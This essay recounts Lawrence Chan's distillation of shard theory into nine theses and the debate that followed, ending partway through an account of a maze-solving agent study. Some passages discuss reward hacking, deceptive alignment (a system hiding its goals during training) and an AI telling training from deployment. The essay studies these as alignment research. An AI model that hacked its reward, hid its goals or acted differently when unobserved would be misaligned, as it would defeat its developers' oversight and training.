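# Lawrence Chan's "Shard Theory in Nine Theses" and the practice of distilling a research agenda before criticising it

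## Shard theory and its scattered statements before December 2022

On 19 December 2022, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan published "Shard Theory in Nine Theses: a Distillation and Critical Appraisal" on LessWrong, a discussion site that carries much of the informal research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Chan restated shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how training produces values in people and machines, as nine numbered claims and gave a verdict on each. LessWrong's users call restating someone else's research in a shorter or clearer form "distillation". Shard theory needed distilling because by late 2022 it had a following, several critics and a good deal of text, but no agreed list of claims.

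### How a reward becomes a shard

The theory takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function turns the outcome into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour that earned a high number more likely. To do this, the algorithm must determine which of the system's many internal computations to strengthen, which is called credit assignment. Many such systems also build a world model, an internal representation of how their surroundings work.

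Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to seek juice. They assume that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random, and that the brain learns both by predicting its sensory input and through reinforcement. Genes supply only crude reward circuitry, such as a circuit that fires when sugar touches the tongue. One day the baby flails, happens to grab some juice and drinks it. The reward circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the drink, including something like "juice in view, so reach". After enough repetitions, the baby reaches for juice whenever it sees it, and as its world model improves, it can seek juice that is out of sight. Pope and Turner call what the baby has learned a "juice-shard". They use "shard" to mean a computation that was learned through past reinforcement and influences decisions in certain contexts.

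David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) sketched a rule for assigning credit that is simple enough for a newborn's brain, which understands very little. After a reward (a lollipop in Udell's example, where Pope and Turner use juice), the brain strengthens whatever ran during the last thirty seconds, except what was already running before that. The rule is imprecise and strengthens random twitches along with useful movements. But twitches do not reliably lead to sugar, so they gain little over time, whereas anything that helps to obtain sugar keeps gaining. Udell concluded that a simple agent ends up with many partial stand-ins for the reward, each with some influence on its behaviour.

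An older child has many shards, and one plan has to serve several of them. Pope and Turner describe this as a kind of bidding, in which an active juice-shard makes the child more likely to settle on plans that its world model predicts will end in juice. Shards can also form around people. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gave the example of a friend's smile in its short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. The smile triggers a reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that preceded it (deciding to meet up, telling a joke), and the person acquires a "friendship-shard" that becomes active when the friend is near.

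For Udell, shard theory is useful because it explains why people sometimes avoid reward. Most people know that heroin would strongly activate their reward circuitry, yet most don't take it, which is puzzling if people simply want reward. According to shard theory, they foresee that the drug would strengthen a new shard at the expense of everything they care about now, so their existing shards weigh against taking it. Turner had made the general point in July 2022 in a post titled "Reward is not the optimization target". If this carries over to machines, the reward function shapes a system's values, but nobody can infer from it what the trained system will want.

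Udell was hopeful about alignment because, on this view, developers would not need to instil exactly the right values. Even a few human-friendly shards among many strange ones, Udell argued, would bargain on people's behalf as the system grew more capable. Steve Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI and whose writing on learning in the brain had fed into the theory, objected that a capable system might modify itself to become more coherent and erase some of its desires, much as a person tries to kick a bad habit. The erased desires might be the ones that concerned human welfare. Udell replied that training can also steer how shards interact. Byrnes agreed that this was worth looking into but did not count it as grounds for optimism.

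### Twelve posts and two meanings

A reader who wanted to check any of this in 2022 had a lot to read. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) gathered twelve posts into a sequence, *Shard Theory*, dated 14 July 2022. The opening post argued that human minds are a neglected source of evidence about alignment. The last, from 2 December, argued against the customary division of the alignment problem into specifying the right objective (outer alignment) and getting the trained system to pursue it (inner alignment). LessWrong's tag page *Shard Theory* (2023) gives estimated reading times for ten of the twelve posts, which total 141 minutes. The main statement, "The shard theory of human values", published on 4 September, is over 7,000 words long and takes up 24 of those minutes. The post on inner and outer alignment takes up another 47.

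A bigger difficulty than length was that the name "shard theory" covered two different things. CHAI presented it as a theory of what human values are and how they form in the brain, while Udell presented it as a research programme on how the rewards given in training relate to the values a trained agent ends up with, with humans as one instance. Evidence against one would not necessarily count against the other. For example, a psychologist could show that Pope and Turner were wrong about the infant brain without refuting their expectations about artificial networks.

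Byrnes complained that the shard theorists used "values" to mean what most people would call desires or preferences. Turner conceded that the usage was unusually broad and that this was a real drawback. Under Turner's definition, if someone becomes reluctant to take a COVID test after a positive result led to lonely isolation, that reluctance counts as a value.

Udell's overview, published in August, was the first serious attempt to organise the material. It appeared more than three weeks before the main statement that it might seem to summarise. The overview is compact and unusually frank about a phenomenon the theory could not explain. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they age, sometimes long after the event and with no new reward or punishment, even though the crude circuitry that assigns credit should have no access to their improved understanding. Udell wrote that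 confusions of this kind might well falsify the theory.

Turner praised the overview but worried that it went too fast for new readers, and said that it explained "shard theory 201" more than "101". Turner also argued in the comments that the theory rules some things out. In obedience experiments, people follow cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Turner attributed this to past reinforcement, which had built up deference in similar situations, and said that it would count against the theory if ordinary people were especially deferential around chihuahuas.

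Another commenter thought that the examples proved less than Udell supposed. Avoiding heroin is evidence against the idea that people want reward itself, but it does not show that shards negotiate, because any agent with goals has reason to protect them from change, however its mind is put together. The same commenter pointed out that "if shard theory is true" makes no sense when shard theory is a research programme, and asked for separate, clearly stated hypotheses so that one could write "if hypothesis X is true" instead. Udell admitted to sloppy phrasing and suggested replacing "true" with "the right basic outlook", which is more modest but no easier to test.

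Three months later Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, reported the same frustration as a reader. Anthis had read several of the posts and found the details interesting but could not see the big picture. Scientists ordinarily use "theory" for a generalisation that data could refute, and they state it in a sentence, a list or an equation near the start of a paper. Anthis could find no such statement and proposed that the name covered four things in sequence. A hunch motivates a question in two parts: how the human brain manages to act in line with its values, and how people might use the answer to align an AI with its designers' values. The theory itself, still being developed, would answer the first part, and insights from it would then help with the second.

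On this reading, Pope and Turner were mostly building a language in which somebody might later state a theory. Anthis compared this language to Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which let people state causal theories clearly but are not themselves a causal theory. Anthis also doubted that shards had so far mattered much to the project. Two of the central posts never use the word "shard", and a reader could replace it with "value" in the main statement and lose very little.

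Writing the question down quickly led to a narrower and better one. A commenter objected that the original assumed brains are aligned with their values, when people's values often contradict one another and only seem coherent because people rationalise them afterwards. A reply dropped the disputed word and asked how genes, in a given culture, reliably produce the influences that lead people to look after their family and friends.

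Turner conceded a good deal in replying to Anthis. Turner wrote that calling the present version a theory may have been a mistake, and that it was not yet at the stage of precise predictions, though it did support informal ones. For example, suppose that developers train an agent on mazes where it starts on the left and the exit, marked in red, is always somewhere in the right half. Turner expected the agent to acquire several tendencies, perhaps one to go right and another to go to red things, and to follow competently whichever one the situation triggered. The rival expectation was that the agent would learn a single search for the exit and use it everywhere. Turner also said that what the name "shard theory" covered unfortunately depended on context. "I'm working on shard theory today" referred to AI, "shard theory predicts that humans do X" referred to people, and "the shard theory posts"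 referred to both. Turner granted that this explanation was still somewhat ambiguous.

Critics meanwhile responded to the parts of the theory they could find. In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued that shard theory's assumption that most brain circuits start out random brings it close to the "blank slate" view of human nature. He cited twin and genetic studies finding that differences between people in political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, with political values at about 40%. Pope was surprised by the charge and roughly guessed that the average trait is about 50% heritable. He said that the theory was about how genes can influence values and made no strong prediction about how heritable those values are, and that the shard theorists should have made this clearer. Miller's evidence therefore counted mainly against a claim that they did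 not recognise as theirs.

In the same month, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised a more concrete proposal, Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds and make them. Soares expected the training to instil a jumble of related goals, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds. He saw no reason why the wish to make diamonds should be the one to survive once the system was smart enough to reflect on conflicts among its goals. Turner replied that an agent that mainly valued diamonds would reject any change to its values that it expected to lead to fewer diamonds. Readers could see where the two actually disagreed because Turner had written out his training plan step by step.

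### The call for distillers

The problem was familiar in the field, and *Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022) had already proposed a remedy. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, under whom Udell later worked on shard theory in a training programme, wrote there in April 2022 that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at making their work intelligible to others. Wentworth attributed this partly to skill and partly to time, since time spent on exposition delays the next result. Wentworth had recently spent about two months turning a rough mathematical argument about abstraction into a readable post, was still not very happy with the explanation, and had not yet written the post explaining why the result was interesting.

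Wentworth proposed dividing the labour so that some people could specialise in explanation. An independent distiller would take published work and supply its motivation, new examples and the core intuition behind the argument. Rob Miles's videos about AI safety came close to this, but for a more popular audience. An adjunct distiller would work with one researcher or a small team and regularly write up what they were thinking and why, which would save them time and might speed up the research. Wentworth's model for this role was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth thought the independent role was limited by how few people could invent examples and find the intuitive story, and that the main obstacle to the adjunct role was finding a team to join.

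LessWrong's tag page *Distillation and Pedagogy* connects the practice with an older idea, "research debt", from Chris Olah, who founded the online journal Distill. On Olah's account, a research field builds up debt when it leaves its results badly explained, much as programmers who take shortcuts work faster at first but create extra work for later.

Byrnes liked the aim but disliked the word "distilling", because in chemistry it means removing everything inessential until something concentrated remains. A dense proof with hardly any English in it is already concentrated, and adding examples, diagrams and explanations of the same point from several angles is what helps a reader. Byrnes would have preferred "pedagogy". Others found that too broad, since it also covers things like how long a lecture should run before a break, and one suggested "explainer".

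More fundamentally, Byrnes also doubted that distillation was a separate activity from original research. Researchers also read things, feel confused and gradually become less so, though they may not write up how it happened. And a person who sets out only to explain an argument may discover that it is wrong, which is an original result. Another commenter attributed the distinction to a view of alignment as similar to mathematics, where the unit of work is a theorem that may be poorly written up but leaves little to dispute. Much alignment research looks more like a long argument, with rejoinders and retractions, which makes it harder to separate explaining from contributing.

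Shard theory belongs on the argumentative side of that line. Wentworth's list of skills centres on finding the intuition behind mathematics, but the shard theory posts contained plenty of intuition and hardly any mathematics. A distiller would have to decide which sentences were claims, whether each claim concerned people or machines, and how strongly the authors meant it. One reader of Wentworth's post asked whether distillers should also look for mistakes, and assumed that they would normally start only once there was some confidence in the original claims. That assumption did not fit shard theory. Even Udell, who was working on the theory and hoped it would succeed, had written in the overview that it was "probably not going to pan out".

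## The nine theses and Chan's verdict on each, December 2022

Chan was not a member of Team Shard, the group around Pope and Turner, and warned at the start of the post that it probably misrepresented the team's beliefs in a few places. Chan had talked with Turner several times beforehand, and two other readers had given substantial feedback. The post was meant for people with a background in machine learning, who did not need the long introductions in earlier explainers.

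After the warning, Chan surveys what shard theorists and their critics had written, including Miller's and Soares's objections. Chan then states the nine theses, gives an opinion on them in a separate section, and ends with proposals for further work. The separation is imperfect because Chan calls parts of theses 6 and 7 controversial while stating them, but a reader can generally tell the restatement from the criticism.

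Chan set out to explain the claims rather than justify them, and asked readers not to blame Team Shard for any missing arguments. This kept the post short, but readers read Chan's objections without having seen the best case for the claims.

| | The claim in plain words | Chan's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents are well modelled as collections of shards, which past reinforcement built and particular contexts activate. | Agrees that researchers need a more detailed picture than a single rational agent, but doubts that shards are the right unit. |
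| 2 | Most shards care about things in the agent's world model, such as juice. Few care about raw sensations or reward. | Agrees that smart agents have world models. Does not separately assess what shards care about. |
| 3 | Shards do not choose actions directly. They bid for plans, in ways that worked in the past. | Agrees that something like reinforcement learning shapes an agent's internals. Does not separately assess the bidding. |
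| 4 | What an agent pursues differs so much from its reward that modelling it as a reward maximiser is a mistake. | Agrees that reward is not always the target, but considers it a decent first approximation, because training favours systems that earn more reward. |
| 5 | Shards that pursue a goal strategically in every context will take control from shards that merely react. | Expects agency to increase if shard theory is right, but is unsure whether shards would seize power or merge. |
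| 6 | An agent's values depend heavily on the course of its training and relatively little on the design of its network. | Expects significant path dependence, but doubts that shard theory offers the most useful way to think about it. Is "quite confused" about network design. |
| 7 | Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the rewards and when it receives them. | Thinks this possible in principle but quite difficult in practice, and wants experiments. |
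| 8 | Goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, is not a problem for alignment. | Likes the idea of solving inner and outer alignment together, but still finds the division useful. |
| 9 | Shard theory is a good model of how people form values. | Leaves the science to experts, but does not find that the theory fits personal experience. |

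Chan gives one joint verdict on theses 1 to 3, so theses 2 and 3 get less scrutiny than the numbering suggests. On thesis 4, Chan agrees only that reward is "not always" the target, which is a weaker claim than the thesis, so the verdict is less favourable than it first appears. If reward is a decent first approximation to what an agent pursues, the thesis as Chan worded it is wrong.

Chan nevertheless admired the project, and called the team's ambition and its progress within a few months the most important part of the assessment. Based on the verdicts, Chan wanted a formal definition of a shard (even a toy one), more engagement with psychology, neuroscience and genetics, and experiments on small networks. These would include looking for shards inside simple trained agents and measuring how far the agents' values depend on training history and network design.

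### What thesis 1 excludes

Thesis 1 could easily be trivial, since almost any theory of the mind divides it into parts. Chan makes the thesis specific by comparing it with three other models of an agent.

In the rational-agent model, the agent has a single utility function that scores every possible state of the world, and it searches for the actions that lead to the highest-scoring state. A baby made of shards need not have a consistent ranking. It may have one shard for juice, another for interacting with adults and a third for toys, and it may turn back and forth between a bottle and an interesting adult.

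Subagent models divide the agent into several smaller agents, each rationally pursuing its own goal. A shard can be much simpler. It may be inactive most of the time, and by default it does not plan. Subagent models also often allow evolution to build in some of the subagents' desires, whereas a shard has to be learned.

The third comparison is with Byrnes's learning-and-steering model, in which a large part of the brain learns from scratch and a much smaller, mostly hardwired part guides it. As Chan read Byrnes, the hardwired part contains social instincts and complex drives such as disgust. Shard theorists allowed only rewards, learning algorithms and a few simple reactions to be innate. (Byrnes objected to this contrast, and Chan added a note to the post saying that it was imprecise.)

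Chan concluded that shard theory allows an agent's parts to be more varied than rival theories do, but is narrower about where values come from. This narrower claim is testable, because a value that past reinforcement played no part in forming would be evidence against it.

A test would still need a way to recognise a shard. As far as Chan could tell, nobody had a precise definition of one or a procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. The theory also did not explain how the built-in reward circuitry works.

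Thesis 3 has similar gaps, though it does make one fairly definite prediction. If bringing up a memory of juice has led the planner to choose plans that end in juice, the juice-shard will learn to bring up that memory at the right moments. If the shard has never drawn the planner's attention to a juice pouch, it is no more likely to do so than to take any other random action. But Chan found no specific claims about what form the bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. Suppose a child has a juice-shard and a shard for pleasing adults, and an adult says no to juice. Without a rule for weighing the bids, the theory is equally consistent with the child obeying and with the child drinking the juice.

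### How an agentic shard could take over

In Chan's mechanism for thesis 5, a strategic "be healthy" shard might steer someone away from a candy store so that the candy-shard never becomes active. The candy-shard then gets no reinforcement, while the health-shard still does. Over time the candy-shard loses influence, and training methods that prune unnecessary circuits may speed this up.

Chan gives a toy model of the idea in a footnote. Each shard produces a number called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into the probability that each shard steers the agent. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Chan gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. If the candy-shard and the health-shard both have a logit of 1, each steers the agent half the time. If reinforcement raises the health-shard's logit to 2 while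 the candy-shard's stays at 1, the candy-shard's share falls to about 27%. If the health-shard's logit rises to 4, the candy-shard's share is e¹/(e¹ + e⁴), or about 5%.

Only the difference between the logits matters. If the candy-shard's logit had also risen to 4, the two shards would still be even. The result therefore depends on assuming that the candy-shard gets no reinforcement, and nothing in the model justifies that assumption. A shard that steers one decision in twenty will sometimes lead to candy, and the reward should then strengthen it again.

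People seem to work more like this than like the footnote. The 2024 essay *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* reviewed Chan's list from the standpoint of psychology and neuroscience, and pointed out that nobody would need to diet if the plan to be healthy were certain to win. Chan's verdict is also more cautious than the toy model, allowing that shards might merge or reconcile. The model cannot represent this because its shards stay separate.

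### Evidence from networks that add

The first of Thesis 6's two claims is that values are very path dependent. Chan illustrates this with a simple agent that starts by underestimating every available action and always takes the one that looks best. Once it finds a route that yields some reward, that route looks better than all the others, and the agent never tries another. Chan also cites McCoy and colleagues, who repeatedly fine-tuned the same language model, BERT, varying only the random seed and the order of the examples. The resulting models generalised differently.

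Chan accepted that some path dependence of this kind is uncontroversial, but expected existing techniques, such as training first on large amounts of data or on human demonstrations, to fix many cases where an agent explores too little. Further training should also remove many quirks that reduce the agent's reward, except in cases of deceptive alignment, where a system hides its real goals by behaving well during training. Chan thought it more productive to work on preventing deceptive alignment.

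The second claim is that values depend relatively little on a network's design, or architecture. In Chan's example, a large transformer (used in most language models) and a large convolutional network (common in image recognition) should end up with qualitatively similar values if they receive the same data in the same order. Chan's evidence against this came from networks that Neel Nanda and others, including Chan, had been studying.

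The networks learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds on a 113-hour clock. The network places the numbers around a circle, each k/113 of a turn beyond the one before, where k is called the frequency. It adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

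A single frequency would give a weak signal, because the best wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, which reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The main model in the paper relied on five "key frequencies". Removing those five reduced performance to chance, while removing the rest slightly improved it.

Chan reported that one-layer transformers with four attention heads learned to add on a 113-hour clock with 3 to 5 key frequencies, while a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plainer kind of network with a comparable number of parameters, used up to 50 of the 56 distinct frequencies.

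Chan argued against thesis 7 by comparing four transformers trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Each training step used the whole dataset, so the order of the examples could not differ either. Three of the networks learned four key frequencies and one learned three, while Nanda's had five, and the frequencies themselves also varied. Someone who knew the training procedure perfectly still could not have predicted which frequencies a network would learn. The same result tends to support the first half of thesis 6, if the random starting point counts as an accident of training.

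It is much less clear what any of this shows about values, since two people can do the same sum in different ways without wanting different things. Chan wrote that a network's mechanisms, "and thus their generalization properties", depend greatly on its architecture, but the point about generalization does not follow from the addition results. Nanda and colleagues trained their main model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on all the others. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% across five random seeds, and there were no other inputs on which a difference in method could have changed the networks' behaviour. The networks also learned from correct answers, without taking actions or receiving rewards.

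Differences in mechanism could still matter in a richer task. In Turner's mazes, an agent that goes right and one that goes to red things behave identically until someone moves the exit to the left. To test thesis 6, one could train networks of different designs on such mazes, in the same order, and see whether they make the same choices when going right and going to red things lead to different places. McCoy and colleagues' result is closer to what Chan needed because the behaviour differed, but it concerns the effects of the random seed and the order of training, not architecture.

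How similar two networks look also depends on how closely one examines them. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the work from addition to other mathematical operations, such as combining two ways of reordering five objects. They distinguished strong universality, the claim that similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the claim that the networks share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They found evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. Networks with different architectures used one family of algorithms, but which circuits they learned, how many, and in what order varied with the random seed and the training settings. Thesis 6 refers only to "qualitatively similar" values, so a shard theorist could cite the shared family of algorithms as support, and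 Chan could cite the differing circuits against it.

Even the shared family is open to dispute. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that Stander and colleagues later found a different algorithm in networks trained on the reordering task. McCracken and colleagues proposed a more abstract algorithm that covers both transformers and MLPs. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

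Their experiments also complicate Chan's comparison between transformers and MLPs. An MLP with one hidden layer that receives raw numbers does learn about half as many frequencies as there are hours on the clock. With more layers or a trainable embedding (a learned table that converts each number into a list of values), it learns far fewer. McCracken and colleagues do not know why either change has this effect. Chan did not say how the MLP received its inputs, so the gap between 5 frequencies and 50 may have had little to do with the transformer's attention mechanism. Depth and embeddings are also parts of a network's design, so Chan was right that design affects mechanism.

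### What the headlines leave out

Chan added the one-sentence versions of the theses to the top of the post after a reader asked for a short summary. They are the easiest part to reuse, and a later post, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, repeats them as the statement of the theory. But several of them differ from the text they summarise.

Thesis 8 is the most misleading when read by itself. "'Goal misgeneralization' is not a problem for AI alignment" sounds like a claim that trained agents will not pursue the wrong goals. Chan attributes almost the opposite view to shard theorists, who think that both inner and outer misalignment may be inevitable. They hope the two can "cancel out", so that developers who understood how values form could train an agent to have good values even with a reward function that does not fully capture what they want.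 Developers do not yet have that understanding. Chan's verdict appears under a different heading, "necessity of studying goal misgeneralization", which turns the claim into one about research priorities. In the 2024 essay, the thesis becomes the claim that people need not worry about this kind of misgeneralization, because studying shards will reveal how rewards and training data produce behaviour. That version keeps some of the reasoning but omits the view that misalignment may be inevitable.

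Thesis 6 has a different problem, which is that anyone who accepts or rejects it has to say which half they mean. The headline also omits the conditions on the half about architecture. The same essay objected that a dog with a human's experiences would still have quite different values. A commenter replied that shard theory predicts this too, because a dog's brain would produce different reward signals and have different abilities. On this reading, architecture makes little difference only when reward signals and abilities are held constant, as they roughly are in Chan's example of two large networks with the same training data. The commenter thought Chan's wording could mislead readers who applied it to animals and people.

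A numbered list also doesn't show how the claims depend on one another. Thesis 4 is supposed to follow from the account of shards in the first three. Thesis 8 depends on something like thesis 7, because developers can offset one kind of misalignment with another only if they can predict what their training will do. Chan's doubts about thesis 7 therefore also apply to thesis 8, though the verdict on thesis 8 does not mention them. Thesis 9 could be false without making the others false, as Chan points out, although that would badly damage the theory's credibility.

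Some of these views are also hard to trace to particular people. Chan names specific posts by shard theorists for theses 4, 7 and 9, and credits the juice example in thesis 1 to Turner and Pope. Thesis 3 includes an unsourced quotation, thesis 8 mostly refers back to thesis 4, and theses 2, 5 and 6 name no shard theory post. This matters most for architecture independence, which Chan calls "very controversial" but introduces only as something shard theorists "sometimes" claim. A reader would have had to search the original posts to learn who had claimed it and how confidently.

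## Replies from the theory's authors and later tests, 2022 to 2026

Readers left 30 comments under *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, and several led to edits or changed what a careful reader could conclude from the post. Soares, who had criticised Turner's diamond plan two months earlier, offered Chan a $3,000 prize for the distillation. He said he would look out for other distillations and might pay $1,000 to $10,000 for ones he liked, but made no promises.

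Soares also suggested three additions: a one-sentence version of each thesis, a tweet-length version of the whole theory, and a list of "security assumptions", meaning conditions a plan can't do without, such as an AI being unable to confidently tell training from deployment. He guessed that the work of extracting the key ideas would improve a distillation more than the additions themselves. Chan had thought the table of contents was enough of a summary, but he put the nine sentences at the top. The list of assumptions, which never appeared, might have been the most useful of the three, because writing it would have meant stating that thesis 8 depends on thesis 7.

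### Two corrections to thesis 1

Byrnes objected to Chan's account of the learning-and-steering model. Byrnes accepted roughly the limits on what is innate that Chan had attributed to shard theory, and used disgust to explain the confusion. The facial movements and feelings of disgust are innate, but the concept is learned and varies between cultures. What triggers disgust is also mostly learned, such as hearing someone say they are about to lick their armpit, although some tastes and smells can trigger it directly. Byrnes had no firm view on deference to authority, where Chan had drawn the sharpest contrast. Chan added a link to the correction.

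Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of posts on the mind as a collection of subagents, made a similar complaint about Chan's contrast between subagents and shards. Like shards, Sotala's subagents could lie dormant. They sent competing bids to a mechanism that chose among them partly based on past reinforcement, and some were "habitual", with little or no planning of their own. Chan, who had relied on more formal models and an essay by Wentworth, conceded the point in the comments and said that Sotala's work was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models Chan had in mind. But Chan did not revise the comparison in the post.

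These corrections weakened thesis 1 more than their friendly tone suggests. Chan had defined the thesis by contrasting it with three rival models. The corrections showed that two of those contrasts were much weaker than they had looked, and left only the contrast with a single rational agent intact.

One reader thought much of shard theory was obvious from introspection and asked why Chan had said it did not fit personal experience. Chan replied that anyone can divide an agent's behaviour into fragments, even if the agent is perfectly rational, so finding fragments is no evidence for the theory. The disputed claim was that the fragments *care about different things*, as a juice-shard and a candy-shard would. The reader asked again for an experience that conflicted with this claim, and Chan did not supply one.

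### Does training select for agents that want reward?

The longest argument concerned thesis 4. Chan's case against it begins with narrow tasks, where many things coincide with reward. An agent that has only seen mazes with the exit on the right can earn full reward by going right. Once training includes exits on the left, always going right no longer earns full reward. As the range of tasks grows, fewer stand-ins match the reward in all of them, and training selects against agents that pursue the imperfect ones. Chan expected agents that directly pursue some representation of reward to do best in the end. This intuition came partly from work on classifiers, where retraining on rebalanced data often removes misleading correlations.

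Byrnes replied that selection comes from programmers as well as from the training run. Programmers do not want reward hacking, so they will choose designs and training methods that avoid it, at least where that is straightforward and they can see the results.

Chan doubted that stopping training early, before the agent learns to exploit a flawed reward, would help much. The programmers need some measure to decide when to stop, and that measure is a second flawed reward, so on Chan's view they end up selecting for the sum of the two. Chan also suspected that many developers would train and evaluate on the same measure, since training directly on a task usually gives the best performance at it.

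Turner thought the comparison with a summed reward was wrong. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how the network's weights change, whereas a stopping rule only picks among networks that training has already produced. Picking the best of 12 runs provides at most log₂(12), or about 3.6, bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Turner thought this was far too little to count as meaningful selection for the second measure.

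His figure covers only the choice among finished runs, but early stopping also involves choosing when to stop within a run. If the developers save 100 versions of the network during each of the 12 runs, they choose among 1,200 candidates, which allows up to 10.2 bits. Neighbouring versions will be much alike, so the real figure is lower, and Turner's point about the weights holds either way. Another commenter proposed training two reward models on different samples of the same preferences, using one to train an agent and the other to decide when to stop, then measuring how well the agent does by the original preferences.

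Byrnes also doubted that an agent must eventually discover how rewarding it is to hack its own reward signal. Byrnes has always avoided cocaine, knowing what it does, and suggested that an AI might likewise learn enough in a protected setting to avoid such temptations later. Chan agreed that reward hacking was not inevitable but still thought it quite likely by default. Chan called the general principle behind the argument relatively uncontroversial: if you select agents hard enough for doing well at X, you should expect agents that care about things like X.

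Turner disputed this, arguing that training cannot distinguish between goals that would have produced the same feedback so far. If training ends this year, an agent that wants human approval gets the same feedback as one that wants human approval until next year and something quite different afterwards. One can answer that the second goal is needlessly complicated, but Turner said the argument then rests on which goals a network learns most easily rather than on selection.

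Turner's analogy was a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows hardly any biology. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, since wolves with rifles would be far fitter than wolves without them. The advantage would be real, but no sequence of mutations leads there, and the gunsmith would have to learn about wolves to know that. Turner argued that selection arguments need an account of the mechanism and that people use them to avoid giving one, but he did not claim that such arguments are always useless.

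A follow-up comment made the same point using the example of hiring a dogsitter. Rejecting candidates who steal during the interview slightly reduces the risk of hiring a thief, but it cannot show what the person hired will do when alone in the house.

Another participant was less worried by this because agents that learn a video game usually still score well from a new starting position, so whatever they are pursuing must be close to the reward in most situations. Turner answered that agents often fail to maximise reward even in training, where they die in games and miss expert tricks. If a glitch in StarCraft had given a million points but required 300 precise actions, the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar would almost certainly never have found it, and the algorithm can only reinforce behaviour that has occurred.

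In this exchange, Turner roughly estimated a 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding *primarily* on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that reward matters to them *at least somewhat* for its own sake, as he thought it does to people. He also said he was fairly confused about people and might easily change his mind. Given the 60% estimate, his disagreement with Chan was smaller than the length of the thread suggests, since both expected reward to be among the things an agent might care about. But Turner thought reward would usually be a poor summary of the agent's goals, where Chan thought it would usually be good enough.

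Turner had the stronger argument about inference, because Chan's principle does need some assumption about which goals are easy for networks to learn. But the same standard applies to shard theory. Thesis 5 is also partly a selection argument, and the mechanism Chan's post gives for it works only if the sidelined shards get no reinforcement. In another discussion, Turner wrote that early versions of shard theory had focused on selection among neural circuits and that he now considered this misguided.

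### Pope's views in 2023

Pope does not seem to have replied under the post. He gave his fullest public answers on the same claims in June 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. His comments bear on several of the theses, though he was not there to rebut Chan.

On thesis 9, Pope was comfortable saying that human learning runs mainly on the same kind of process as deep learning, since both brains and language models get most of their abilities by predicting incoming data, with a smaller amount of reinforcement to direct them. Filan summarised the theory as saying that people are born with a randomly scrambled cortex. Pope replied that genes do specify the structure of the cortex at birth, but that this specification contains little information about behaviour, and that genes exactly specify some other circuits for particular behaviours. This position is more careful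 than the "blank slate" Miller had attacked.

Pope also gave a reason to discount Chan's remark about personal experience, though he was discussing a different claim. Introspection shows people the result of learning, while shard theory is about the process that produced it. ChatGPT is often wrong when asked how it thinks, and Pope saw no reason to take people's reports of their own thinking literally either, although he allowed that they are some evidence. The same objection applies to shard theorists, who also relied on everyday human examples.

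For thesis 4 he pointed to GPT-4, which learned by minimising its errors in predicting text but does not have that as its goal. This is a good example against the general idea that systems adopt as a goal whatever their training measured. It is less relevant to reinforcement learning on tasks, where a system acts and can gain by thinking about how its actions will score.

On thesis 7, Filan asked Pope why researchers should not look for a method of pointing an AI at whatever goal its designers choose. Pope said, without much confidence, that he did not think such a method exists. He wanted AIs to form values through the process that gives people theirs, for the same reason that someone copying a painting might do better with a painter than with a camera. The camera captures the visible surface more exactly, but a painter also reproduces things nobody thought to ask for, such as the texture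 of the brushwork.

This is hard to reconcile with thesis 7 as Chan stated it, that developers could work backwards from desired values to a training schedule. It also seems at odds with Turner's plan for an AI that values diamonds, a highly arbitrary goal. Pope might have accepted the thesis only for human-like values. Because Chan's list attributes its theses to "shard theory" as a whole, it can't show that the theory's two founders may have meant different things.

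### The maze experiment and the end of the theorising

Chan had suggested looking for shards in small trained agents, particularly those of Langosco and colleagues, who had shown in 2022 that agents can competently pursue the wrong goal. When a reader asked how, Chan sketched some possibilities using an agent that learned to run right in a platform game instead of collecting a coin. Researchers could find the circuit responsible, see how it develops during training, then retrain the agent to seek the coin and watch what changes.

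In 2023 Turner and colleagues published "Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network", which studied another of Langosco's agents. It is unclear whether Chan's suggestion influenced this work, and Turner had already been thinking about mazes. The agent was a mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. It was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to where the two routes split.

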